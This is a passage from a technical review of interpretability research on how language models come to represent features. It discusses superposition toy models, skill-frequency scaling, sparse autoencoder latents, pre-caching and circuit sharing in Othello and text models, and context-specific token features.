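Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where the experimenters choose each importance *I*ᵢ.

The smallest interesting case has two features and room for one number. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance *I*, and let each be active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* then stands for feature 1 and a negative *h* for feature 2. This works perfectly unless both are active. When both are, they partly cancel, and the network underestimates each by the smaller of the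 two values. The average losses are:

| What the network stores | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4) |
| Feature 2 only | *p*/3 − *p*²/4 |
| Both, in opposite directions | (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 |

(In the first two rows, the network's best option for the dropped feature is always to output its average value.)

When features are rare, dropping one adds a loss roughly proportional to *p*, while storing both adds a loss proportional to *p*², because the features interfere only when they occur together. Storing both in the same dimension therefore gives a lower loss if *p* is small enough. For two equally important features, the threshold is *p* = 0.57. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, the threshold falls to 0.16, above which the network does better to drop feature 2. If feature 2 is ten times as important, the threshold is again 0.16, but above it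 the network does better to drop feature 1.

Elhage and colleagues compared such calculations with trained networks, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and training ten networks for each setting. The three outcomes appeared roughly where the theory predicts, with abrupt changes between them. Larger networks behaved similarly. With 20 features of steadily falling importance and five dimensions, a network kept only the five most important features when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, the network began to overlap them, starting with the less important ones.

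The interference a feature causes depends on how often it is active at the same time as the features that share its space, so it can't be treated as a fixed number *c*. Representing a rare feature reduces the loss only a little, but it also causes little interference, and if all features become rarer together, the network can represent more of them. A feature that is much rarer than the others still tends to be left out. In one experiment, a network represented five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When the experimenters made one of them rare enough, the network dropped it and represented the other four as two opposite pairs.

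All of this assumes that features are selected individually. Each feature has its own importance and, as Chan noted of such toy models, is supplied ready-made, so no computation could produce feature 2 as a by-product of feature 1. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can calculate absolute values while its features are in superposition, but they supplied those features too. Their model can explain which of the supplied features a network keeps when it lacks room for all of them, but not how features arise.

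### How often a skill is needed

Researchers can't set how important a feature is in ordinary text, but they can measure how often something occurs. Michaud and colleagues tested their quantization model on the 500 artificial subtasks, but they meant it to apply to language models too. Suppose the *k*th most used skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1). After a network has learned the first *n* skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the sum of the remaining frequencies, which shrinks roughly as *n*^−α. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, so the removable loss shrinks roughly as the size to the power −α.

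This lets researchers infer the distribution of skills, which they can't see, from a loss curve they can measure. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss fell with size with an exponent of α = 0.083. The frequency of the *k*th most used skill should then fall as *k*^−1.083, so models should use the 100th skill about 12 times as often as the 1,000th.

To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated how changing each weight would change the loss. Tokens with similar results probably rely on the same parts of the network, so Michaud and colleagues grouped them and treated each group as a skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, which would make the 100th skill about 17 times as common as the 1,000th. They put the uncertainty in the exponent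 at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the prediction but also with quite different ones.

A more precise match wouldn't decide between shared computation and individual selection, because the model ranks skills, and a skill can be either. Michaud and colleagues define a skill as a module that might retrieve a single fact or carry out a whole algorithm. Most of their groups each involved predicting a single token, which looks like a narrow skill. But one group involved continuing numerical sequences, with many different number tokens to predict. If a single mechanism does this, it counts as one skill in their ranking, however many features it yields. The model could therefore be right that skills are selected by frequency even if most features are by-products of a few general skills.

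Later work still gives frequency a role, but a smaller one. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper's domino model fits published results on training steps somewhat better, though it isn't presented as a full account of scaling. Frequency may therefore predict which skills a network has room for better than it predicts when the network learns them. Difficulty also matters, both for the easy and hard features above and in the language-model experiments by Huang and colleagues.

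### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

The most direct evidence on the frequency of concepts comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They looked for latents specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt, had it describe the five latents that responded most strongly, and asked a person to judge whether any description singled out the concept.

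Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. For each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below 1/*A*, where *A* is the number of latents that activated at least once in a large sample of text. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million latents did, so the threshold was a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with about a billion latents that activate.

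Templeton and colleagues' comparison of three SAEs suggests that this threshold depends on the SAE rather than on what Claude learned, at least over the range of sizes compared. They caution that they trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's own training data, so they can't tell which of the two sets of text matters. But all three SAEs were applied to the same layer of the same finished model, and the threshold moved with the size of the SAE. An element that text mentions once in 5 million tokens would probably have no latent in the smallest SAE but would have one in the largest, although nothing in Claude had changed.

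Claude also knows things that have no latent of their own. It can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The missing boroughs might have features that a bigger SAE would reveal. Alternatively, Claude might represent them through combinations of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. In that case, training need not have produced a separate feature for each borough.

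### Features that fade during training

You can't tell from a finished model which features it learned first or which ones it has lost. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed features through the training of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, language models with about a billion parameters each. They used a crosscoder, a variant of an SAE that learns one list of latents for several saved copies of a network, so they didn't have to match up the latents of separately trained SAEs.

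Their test was grammatical agreement, as in choosing between "the dogs *run*" and "the dogs *runs*". For each latent in each copy, they estimated how much worse the model would do without it, an amount they call the indirect effect, or IE. They then calculated what share of the latent's total effect belonged to each copy:

share in copy *c* = |IE in copy *c*| / Σ |IE in each copy|.

Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion. The latents kept changing throughout. Many of the important early ones detected particular strings, such as the word fragment "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, one latent detected plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". A latent for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had 82% of its measured effect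 in the final copy.

In the quantization model, a network adds skills to those it already has. The Pythia result revises this part of the model, because the detector for "-ans" lost most of its effect on agreement as broader detectors took over. By the end of training, that detector may be a leftover of the kind Saphra describes.

BLOOM showed a similar change across languages. Early in training, it had a main-verb detector that worked only in English, and later it had more detectors that worked in several languages. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, its accuracy barely changed, but the languages came to share more of their ten most important latents, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Sharing among those languages had dipped slightly before it rose. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and most of the latents Hindi shared with other languages had to do with punctuation.

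A detector that works in both French and English is one feature with two uses, and it could have been worth learning for its combined benefit in the two languages. These broader features are therefore not necessarily evidence for shared computation. Bayazit and colleagues did not test whether a single mechanism produces several of them.

Features that emerged after accuracy on agreement levelled off may still have been useful. The training loss covers every token in the text, so they may have helped with other predictions. The method is also limited because Bayazit and colleagues estimated effects from gradients and labelled the latents by hand. They examined only one middle layer, so a feature that seems to fade may have moved to another layer.

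Frequency doesn't easily explain the order in which these features became important. Prepositions are among the most common words in English, so a model that learned features in order of frequency should have a preposition detector early. But among copies of Pythia saved after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, the last accounted for 99% of such a detector's effect on subject-verb agreement. The model may have recognised prepositions long before that, perhaps through other latents, without using them to choose the verb.

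## Board squares the next move does not need: Othello and next-token prediction

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own, and the trapped tiles then become the player's. Researchers have trained transformers, called OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from a list of the squares played so far, with one token per square. These networks never receive the board itself, but linear probes can read from their activations whether a square is empty, holds a tile of the player about to move, or holds one of the opponent's.

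Some of this information doesn't help predict the next move. For example, a square may be so closely surrounded that the same moves would be legal whichever player owned it. Rofin and colleagues asked why a network trained only to predict the next token represents such squares. They answer that a feature at one turn can get its training signal from other turns.

### Three routes for the training signal

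The training loss is a sum *L*₁ + *L*₂ + …, where *L*ⱼ is the loss of the prediction at position *j*. Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training can change the activation at a given layer and position *i*. In direct learning, the training signal comes from the prediction at position *i*. In pre-caching, it comes from predictions at later positions, which depend on the activation through attention. In circuit sharing, the signal does not pass through the activation and changes it only through the weights that all positions share.

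An invented network with a single weight *a* makes the split concrete. It reads two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes *h*₁ = *ax*₁ at the first position and *h*₂ = *ax*₂ at the second. The first prediction uses *h*₁, while the second uses *h*₂ and also, through attention, *h*₁. The slope of the total loss with respect to *a* is then

d*L*/d*a* = *x*₁ ∂*L*₁/∂*h*₁ + *x*₁ ∂*L*₂/∂*h*₁ + *x*₂ ∂*L*₂/∂*h*₂.

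For the activation *h*₁, these terms are the direct, pre-cached and shared parts, in that order. If *h*₁ affects neither prediction, only the shared part remains. Training will still adjust *a* to improve *h*₂, and this will also change *h*₁.

In a real network, Rofin and colleagues separate the parts by computing each gradient twice. Let *g*ⱼ be the ordinary gradient of *L*ⱼ, and let *g̃*ⱼ be the gradient when the chosen activation counts as a fixed number that training can't alter. Then

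direct = *g*ᵢ − *g̃*ᵢ,

pre-cached = Σ (*g*ⱼ − *g̃*ⱼ), summed over *j* ≠ *i*,

shared = Σ *g̃*ⱼ, summed over all *j*.

Added together, the *g̃* terms cancel and leave the whole gradient, so the split is exact. (Positions before *i* contribute nothing to the pre-cached part, because a transformer can't read ahead.)

The shared part is the remainder, which contains every signal that bypasses the chosen activation. It also depends on the position under study. In the small example, the last term is shared for *h*₁ but direct learning for *h*₂. So a feature with a large shared part at one position can still have been directly useful at another.

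### How much each route contributed

A gradient affects all the weights at once, and most of its effect has nothing to do with any one feature. To isolate a feature, Rofin and colleagues first train a network normally and fit a probe, which gives the feature's direction *w*. They then train the network again from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order, so that it retraces its steps. At each step they compare the feature's current reading with its reading in the finished network:

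*R* = ½(⟨*w*, *r*⟩ − ⟨*w*, *r**⟩)²,

where *r* is the current activation and *r** is the finished one. If the current reading is 0.2 and the finished one is 1, for example, the mismatch *R* is 0.32.

The influence of one part of the gradient is the inner product of that part with the gradient of *R*. Training moves the weights against the loss gradient, so a part with positive influence brings the feature closer to its finished form. If the shared part of a step would raise the reading from 0.2 to 0.3, it counts as reducing the mismatch by about 0.08. For plain gradient descent with small steps, the sum of all three influences over training, multiplied by the step size, roughly equals the mismatch at the start. Rofin and colleagues used Adam, which carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales each weight's update, so they kept a separate momentum for each part and applied the same rescaling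 to all three.

This measure divides credit for a feature among the routes in the actual training run. It can't show what the network would have learned with one route blocked, because another route might have supplied the feature instead. To find that out, researchers have to retrain the network with that route blocked.

### Closing a route

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced myopic training, which blocks pre-caching. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but gradients from their losses don't flow back to the earlier activations. The model therefore doesn't learn to compute something at one position merely because a later position could use it.

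They tested it on a task where pre-caching is valuable. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number *x* and usually only has to repeat it. With probability *p*, it must instead output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once in the last layer is hard. The task is much easier if the model computes sin(10*x*) at each position in advance, although that value is useless for the position's own output.

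Normally trained networks did this. Their losses, divided by *p*, were between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Myopic networks scored between 0.97 and 1.26. The strongest evidence comes from *p* = 0.01, where a given sine has a 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, chance of never being used, and the normal network still learned to compute it. A feature that never helps at its own position and helps later only one time in ten can therefore be worth learning for that later use alone.

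Rofin and colleagues block circuit sharing with untied training, which uses one set of weights for positions before some point in the sequence and another for positions after it. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones. If the network is also myopic, its early weights get no training signal from the second part of the sequence.

They tried all four combinations on two small tasks. In Majority, the network receives ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever are most frequent so far. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the random half, but it is essential for predicting the second half. In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first. The useful feature during the random half is "the previous token was A", which a later attention layer can detect.

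On both tasks, probes read the feature least reliably from the random half of the myopic untied networks, and opening either route made them more reliable. On Majority, the influence measure was consistent with these results. The feature came mainly from circuit sharing during the random half, but this reversed at the tenth token, where the feature first helps with the next prediction.

Pre-caching also mattered on Conditioned Majority, where networks without it got the first token of the second half right only 76% of the time, whether or not their weights were tied. The others reached 99% or 100%. The solution needs two attention steps, and myopic training does not encourage a network to prepare for the second. Blocking circuit sharing did not cause a similar drop in accuracy. If anything, the untied network represented the feature better than the normal one, and Rofin and colleagues suspect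 that shared gradients had led the normal network to a less robust shortcut.

### Tiles that matter and tiles that don't

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million randomly generated Othello games. They called a tile useful on a given board if giving it to the other player would change the set of legal moves. At every layer, probes decoded useful tiles better than useless ones, and the gap widened with depth.

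They then measured influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth turn. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part of the signal.

| Part of the signal | Tiles that affect the next move | Tiles that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

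For tiles that don't affect the next move, the influence of direct learning is indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both have a positive influence. Most of the total comes from circuit sharing. Using the midpoint of each interval, sharing contributes 6.4 out of 7.2, and pre-caching contributes 1.8. Tiles that do affect the next move get about as much from sharing, and a similar amount from direct learning, which would explain why probes read them better. It is less clear why pre-caching has no detectable influence on these tiles, since later turns could presumably use them too.

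These intervals come from a single training run, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with a different random start. Rofin and colleagues also describe the results for individual squares as noisy. To check for pre-caching, they trained a myopic version, which represented the board much less well. But the myopic network was also unstable in training and never predicted moves as well as the normal one, so it may represent the board poorly partly because it is a worse network overall. They didn't train an untied version, so the evidence for circuit sharing in Othello comes only from the influence measure.

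The right-hand column shows that the network represents tiles that contribute nothing to its next prediction, but this does not by itself support the shared-computation account, because both columns concern the same features. Rofin and colleagues used one probe for each square at a given layer and turn, and sorted the boards by whether the tile on that square mattered. The owner of D3 matters on some boards and not on others, and a network that learns to track it where it matters will tend to track it on the rest as well.

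So the experiment shows only support for the claim that circuit sharing spreads a useful feature to places where it is useless. It doesn't identify any feature whose saving *s*ᵢ, added up over all turns and games, was too small to justify learning it on its own.

### A board that is only good enough

If the direct signal favours tiles that affect the next move, a network could predict moves very well and still represent the rest of the board poorly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why the usual test, which checks whether predicted moves are legal, would miss this. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns have 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, without tracking how many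 discs each column holds.

The counts matter only when a column is nearly full. More generally, the Myhill-Nerode theorem about formal languages implies that any two distinct states of such a game allow different continuations, but the difference may appear only after many moves. (The theorem treats two boards as one state if they allow exactly the same continuations.) A model would therefore have to get every distinction right to predict every move perfectly, but it could miss a great many of them and still be almost perfect.

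Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. The network should accept the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. Their clearest example is a transformer trained on directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. It chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, but the street map implied by its choices included flyovers and physically impossible streets, and its routes broke down when the researchers added detours. They also found Othello networks that did well on the usual measures but were far from recovering the game's true states.

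Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied what a trained Othello network carries over to new tasks. They created 100 small tasks by randomly labelling each board 0 or 1. For each task, they briefly trained a copy of the network on 100 examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for different move orders that lead to the same board, and should usually distinguish between different boards. They scored both tendencies from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

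The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had made the network no better at recognising the same board and more likely to confuse different ones. (These tests used openings of ten moves, so they say little about crowded boards later in the game.)

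Networks of all five types tested gave more similar answers to two different boards if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network of another type, Mamba, to output the full board, it often got tiles wrong but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that useful tiles had a larger direct influence.

The transformer had still learned something about the other tiles. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to report which player had more tiles, a question in which every tile counts equally. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. That would be hard to explain if it had learned only about tiles that affect the next move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic still in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.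 They trained models from seven families, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching what the models had learned to the correct board positions, without labelled examples. Their result doesn't conflict with the errors in the predicted boards, because learning where the squares are requires less than learning who owns each tile.

### The same rule on every square

Circuit sharing applies the same weights at every turn, but it doesn't require the network to treat every square the same way. Othello's rule for capturing tiles is the same all over the board, so a network could conceivably use one procedure to update all the squares. That shared computation would then produce the whole family of features that represent who owns each square. Or the network could learn separate detectors for D3, F6 and every other square, and run all of them at every turn.

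Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis that supports separate detectors. According to this analysis, an eight-layer Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that are each right most of the time. Under one such rule, when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. The rule sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the result.

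The same analysis found 610 neurons that each detected, almost without error, arrangements of tiles that make one particular move legal. Ablating such neurons in the middle layers reduced the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, while the average change for other squares was 0.03%. Individual selection predicts damage confined to one member of a family. Each of these neurons is also clearly useful on its own, since it helps to predict a move.

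The analysts couldn't rule out that the network contains a compact procedure alongside these rules, but it may have too few layers for one. Which tiles a move captures depends on who owned them before, which depends on earlier captures, and so on back through as many as 60 moves. A network with eight layers can't carry out 60 steps one after another, so a large collection of local shortcuts might be close to the best it can do. If so, the result is better evidence of what eight layers can compute than of whether training favors separate detectors.

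### Reading ahead in ordinary text

In text, the counterpart of a useless tile is information that doesn't help predict the next token but might help with a later one. Researchers had already found that a language model's activations at one token contain some information about later tokens. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations, pre-caching and what they call breadcrumbs. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later, so the model doesn't need to prepare specially for later tokens.

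They trained the small, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture both ways. The normal version reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from reading earlier text, though it hadn't learned to compute anything at one position for the sake of later ones.

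A small gap might still hide a model that sacrifices its next prediction for the sake of later ones. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read the earlier activations of the normal model and devoted itself entirely to the next token. It improved the loss only from 3.28 to 3.26, so the normal model was giving up very little. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions use. When they repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. (They started from models that had already been trained normally, because training the largest ones from scratch would have needed more data.)

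Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in much smaller networks. They trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The normal networks had a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, averaged over ten random starts. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching.

The difference of 0.76 is more than six times the one in GPT-2, which is odd if pre-caching grows with model size. The experiments differed in data, length of training and, apparently, method. Before a later position can read an earlier activation, the network's weights convert it into a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information passed on. Wu and colleagues blocked the training signal from later predictions at the activation, so it could still improve the weights that do the conversion. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking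 it after the conversion, which would leave those weights to learn only from each position's attention to itself. This stricter block could cause some of the damage in their myopic networks, including the one for Othello.

The problem affects their findings about individual features less, because they also applied the influence measure to normal networks. They examined 20 grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun or the subject of its verb. Probes could detect these about equally well in normal and myopic networks, and direct influence exceeded pre-cached influence at every layer. Simple syntax therefore doesn't need pre-caching, which makes sense because the current word's grammatical role helps predict the next word.

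The exception was a feature that represents how far into the story a word occurs. The networks received only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer the position from the content. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did, and its influence began partway through training. One feature is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.76, so most of what pre-caching contributed to these stories remains unidentified.

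### Gemma 2 without its training history

Retraining a large language model to measure influence would be far too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues derived a substitute that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature at one position and record how much the model's predictions change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The ratio

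*Q* = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

is low if the feature mainly affects the next token and high if it mainly affects later ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the model fits its data perfectly, *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence.

They computed *Q* for 14,565 SAE latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, over about ten tokens of following text. Latents for the article "An" and for determiners before nouns had a *Q* of about 0.01, meaning that nearly all of their effect was on the next token. A latent for legal prohibitions had a *Q* of 0.85, and one for class and method definitions in computer code had a *Q* of over 13,000. A ratio that large mostly means that removing the latent barely changed the next prediction. Latents related to code, mathematics or text structure were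 more common at both ends of the range. This classification is rough, because one language model wrote descriptions of the latents and another sorted the descriptions.

*Q* describes only the region around the finished model, so it can't show why a latent first appeared. It also leaves out circuit sharing, which contributed most to the Othello model's features for squares the next move does not need.

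Rofin and colleagues then used the ratio to test whether pre-caching explains why activations contain information about later words. They trained linear maps on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which latents lay closest to the directions the maps used. If the model were storing information for later use, latents with a high *Q* should have contributed most. They contributed less than latents with a low *Q* at every distance. A linear map could miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the result favours breadcrumbs. Most of the information about later words in Gemma's activations seems to come from features that also help predict the next one.

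## Features for one word in one context, and whether the tool creates them

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found the feature for "the" in mathematical text by training SAEs on a transformer with only one layer and 512 neurons. Their SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. Even the smallest had a latent for "the" in mathematics, and one of the larger SAEs had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

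They hadn't expected to find a hundred latents for "the" in a network with only 512 neurons, and they found the same pattern for "a", "of" and full stops. The network could have learned these features because each is useful on its own, or because a shared computation produces them. The SAE could also have created them. The network might represent only words and topics, and the SAE might assemble a latent for each combination of the two.

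### What "the" in mathematics predicts

The latent for "the" in mathematics makes words like "denominator" and "latter" more likely to come next. It also responds to "special" and "this", which can come before the same nouns. Larger SAEs have narrower versions, including one for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier" and one for abstract algebra that promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

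These effects are good evidence that the latents reflect something in the network. An SAE learns only to reconstruct activations and gets no information about how the network uses them afterwards, so nothing in its training makes its latents raise the probability of sensible next words.

As another check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the scrambled network. Many of its latents fired on single words, such as "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary bits of code or LaTeX that the researchers couldn't interpret. So coherent latents for a word in a topic seem to depend on what the network learned. But the network might still have learned separate features for "the" and for mathematics, rather than a single feature for "the" in mathematical text.

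### A word plus a topic, or a code for the pair

Bricken and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Are 'Token in Context' Features Real?" A network could represent "the" in mathematics with a compositional code, by activating one feature for "the" and another for mathematics, or with a local code, by activating a single feature specific to that pair.

Bricken and colleagues believe that networks use a local code to some extent, because it makes their predictions sharper. A network gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and adding 1 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. In a one-layer network, the effects of features on the logits roughly add up. Suppose the logit of "quotient" should be 0 after "of" in a recipe, 1 after "the" in a recipe, and 3 after "of" in an algebra text. A compositional code then has to give it 1 + 3 = 4 after "the" in an algebra text.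 If the best value there is 6, the network needs something that responds to the combination of "the" and algebra and adds the missing 2.

The words that each latent favours don't show whether the code is compositional. A compositional code would also favour "quotient" after "the" in algebra, because "quotient" is both a noun and an algebra word. The relevant difference is the missing 2, and the argument doesn't establish how large such gaps are in practice.

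Even a large gap wouldn't show that the network learned the pair separately, because a single unit that responds to any article in any technical text could account for the gap in dozens of pairs. Researchers could measure the gap for every pair in a grid of 50 words and 20 contexts. If a shared computation accounts for the gaps, their sizes should follow a few simple patterns across the grid. Separate detectors could produce unrelated values, but they would also produce patterns if the language itself has them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that these features might form a two-dimensional family, with the word and the context as its coordinates, which would be consistent with a shared computation.

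The case against a local code is that an SAE could produce one even if the network had none. Suppose the network represents "the" and mathematics as perpendicular directions of length 1 and adds them. An SAE can describe the sum exactly with two latents, each with a coefficient of 1, or with a single latent that points halfway between the two directions and has a coefficient of √2. The penalty in these SAEs is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which is 2 for the separate latents and 1.41 for the pair latent, so the pair latent has the lower penalty. But the SAE needs enough latents to cover the pairs. Representing 50 words and 20 contexts separately takes 70 latents, while representing every pair takes 1,000.

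Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may push too far towards sparsity, and that a better method might find a more compositional code in the same network. If so, the pair latents would belong in the middle of Chan's spectrum, where a tool has sorted the inputs into cases.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reported in a comment published with the paper that he had replicated its core results on another one-layer network, where many latents were also interpretable. About 4% of his latents lay mostly on a single neuron, another 4% lay on two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread more widely. This spread makes it hard to test whether each pair has its own detector, because there is usually no single neuron to remove.

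### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

In one example from Bricken and colleagues, the network does seem to need a separate representation for a word in a particular language. The word "die" is an article in German but has to do with death or dice in English, so the network can't predict what follows it just by adding a general effect of "die" to a general effect of German.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, traced how a network combines a German context with particular sequences of tokens. They studied a neuron that responds to German text in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, one of the smallest in the series. Fixing the neuron at its average value on English text raised the model's loss on German text by over 10%.

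Some of the increase in loss was direct, because the neuron makes common German tokens more likely. The rest came through later layers, which detect common German sequences and predict how they continue. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token sequences. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences that depended on the neuron, so the result doesn't show how many German phrases work this way.

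Saved copies of the model from different points in training indicate that these trigram features did not grow out of a shared signal for German, although the finished network makes it look as if they did. The network learned nearly all the trigrams around checkpoint 10, at about the same time as it learned to detect German. Until about checkpoint 30, ablating the German neuron had hardly any effect on them. The dependence then grew gradually through the rest of training. On German text in general, the damage from ablation rose from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100.

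So the network could predict the trigrams before its predictions depended on German context. Both parts were useful separately, as the individual-selection account predicts, and training joined them later. The result resembles a shared context signal with a separate lookup for each phrase, but the lookups already worked without the signal. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning one made from existing circuits.

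The trigrams appeared together, but this doesn't show that they share a computation. The model improved sharply on both English and German at the same point in training. Quirke and colleagues suspect this was partly due to the warm-up period, when the training steps gradually get larger.

It is less clear why training joined the two parts, because the trigram predictions barely improved afterwards. Quirke and colleagues speculate that joining them reduces interference. Trigram detectors in superposition can respond weakly to unrelated text, and making them depend on the German neuron would suppress those responses. If so, the benefit would be mainly on text that doesn't contain the trigrams.

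They also found 229 neurons that were good at detecting German at some point in training. Most lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss. These neurons may be by-products that the network never used. Alternatively, the network may have used them, with enough neurons carrying the same information that the others could compensate when one was ablated.

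German articles are a good place to look for a shared computation because their form depends on the noun's gender and grammatical case. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) describes a test of whether six language models memorise articles from context or use abstract representations of grammar. It looks at the changes needed to swap one article for another. For example, "der" becomes "die" when a subject changes from masculine to feminine, and also when a feminine noun changes from an indirect object to a subject. In a network that represents gender and case separately, these should be different changes, even though the words are the same.

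### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues call it feature splitting when a larger SAE replaces broad latents with narrower ones. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

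They conjecture that the network has a definite set of features arranged in tight clusters, and that a small SAE covers each cluster with one broad latent. This would explain why some latents in their small SAEs fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. These latents seemed strange because the network could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using the neurons the SAEs were trained on. In larger SAEs, they found many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with a different effect on predictions.

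But a compositional code could produce the same sequence. A small SAE would have latents for words and topics, and a larger one would also have room for latents for the word-topic pairs that make its descriptions sparser. Splitting also doesn't have to end at a definite set of features. If the network represents a continuous quantity, latents can divide its range more and more finely.

A related problem, absorption, can make a broad feature seem to disappear. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a latent for words that start with S that fails to fire on some of those words. Suppose the SAE also has a latent for "snake" whose direction already includes the "starts with S" part. The SAE can then reconstruct the activation with one latent instead of two, so the broad latent doesn't fire on "snake", although the network still represents the first letter. Similarly, a network could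 have a general feature for "the" even if no latent in a large SAE fires on every "the".

One way to look for broader parts inside narrow latents is to train another SAE on them, as Patrick Leask and colleagues did in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A latent for "the" in mathematics, for example, might split into one part for "the" and another for mathematics.

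This would show that the latent's direction has simpler parts, but not that the network computes the latent from those parts. Separate detectors for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics can also have overlapping directions.

### When a general latent is cheaper

The SAE's penalty can also determine whether it reports several specific features or one general feature. Zhang and colleagues work this out for a family such as apple, banana and pear. Each fruit has the direction

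*u*ᵢ = *v* + α*r*ᵢ,

where *v* is the direction common to all fruit, *r*ᵢ is what is specific to fruit *i*, and α is the size of the specific part. The directions *v* and *r*ᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If a text activates *k* fruits at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, *kv* plus α times each active *r*ᵢ.

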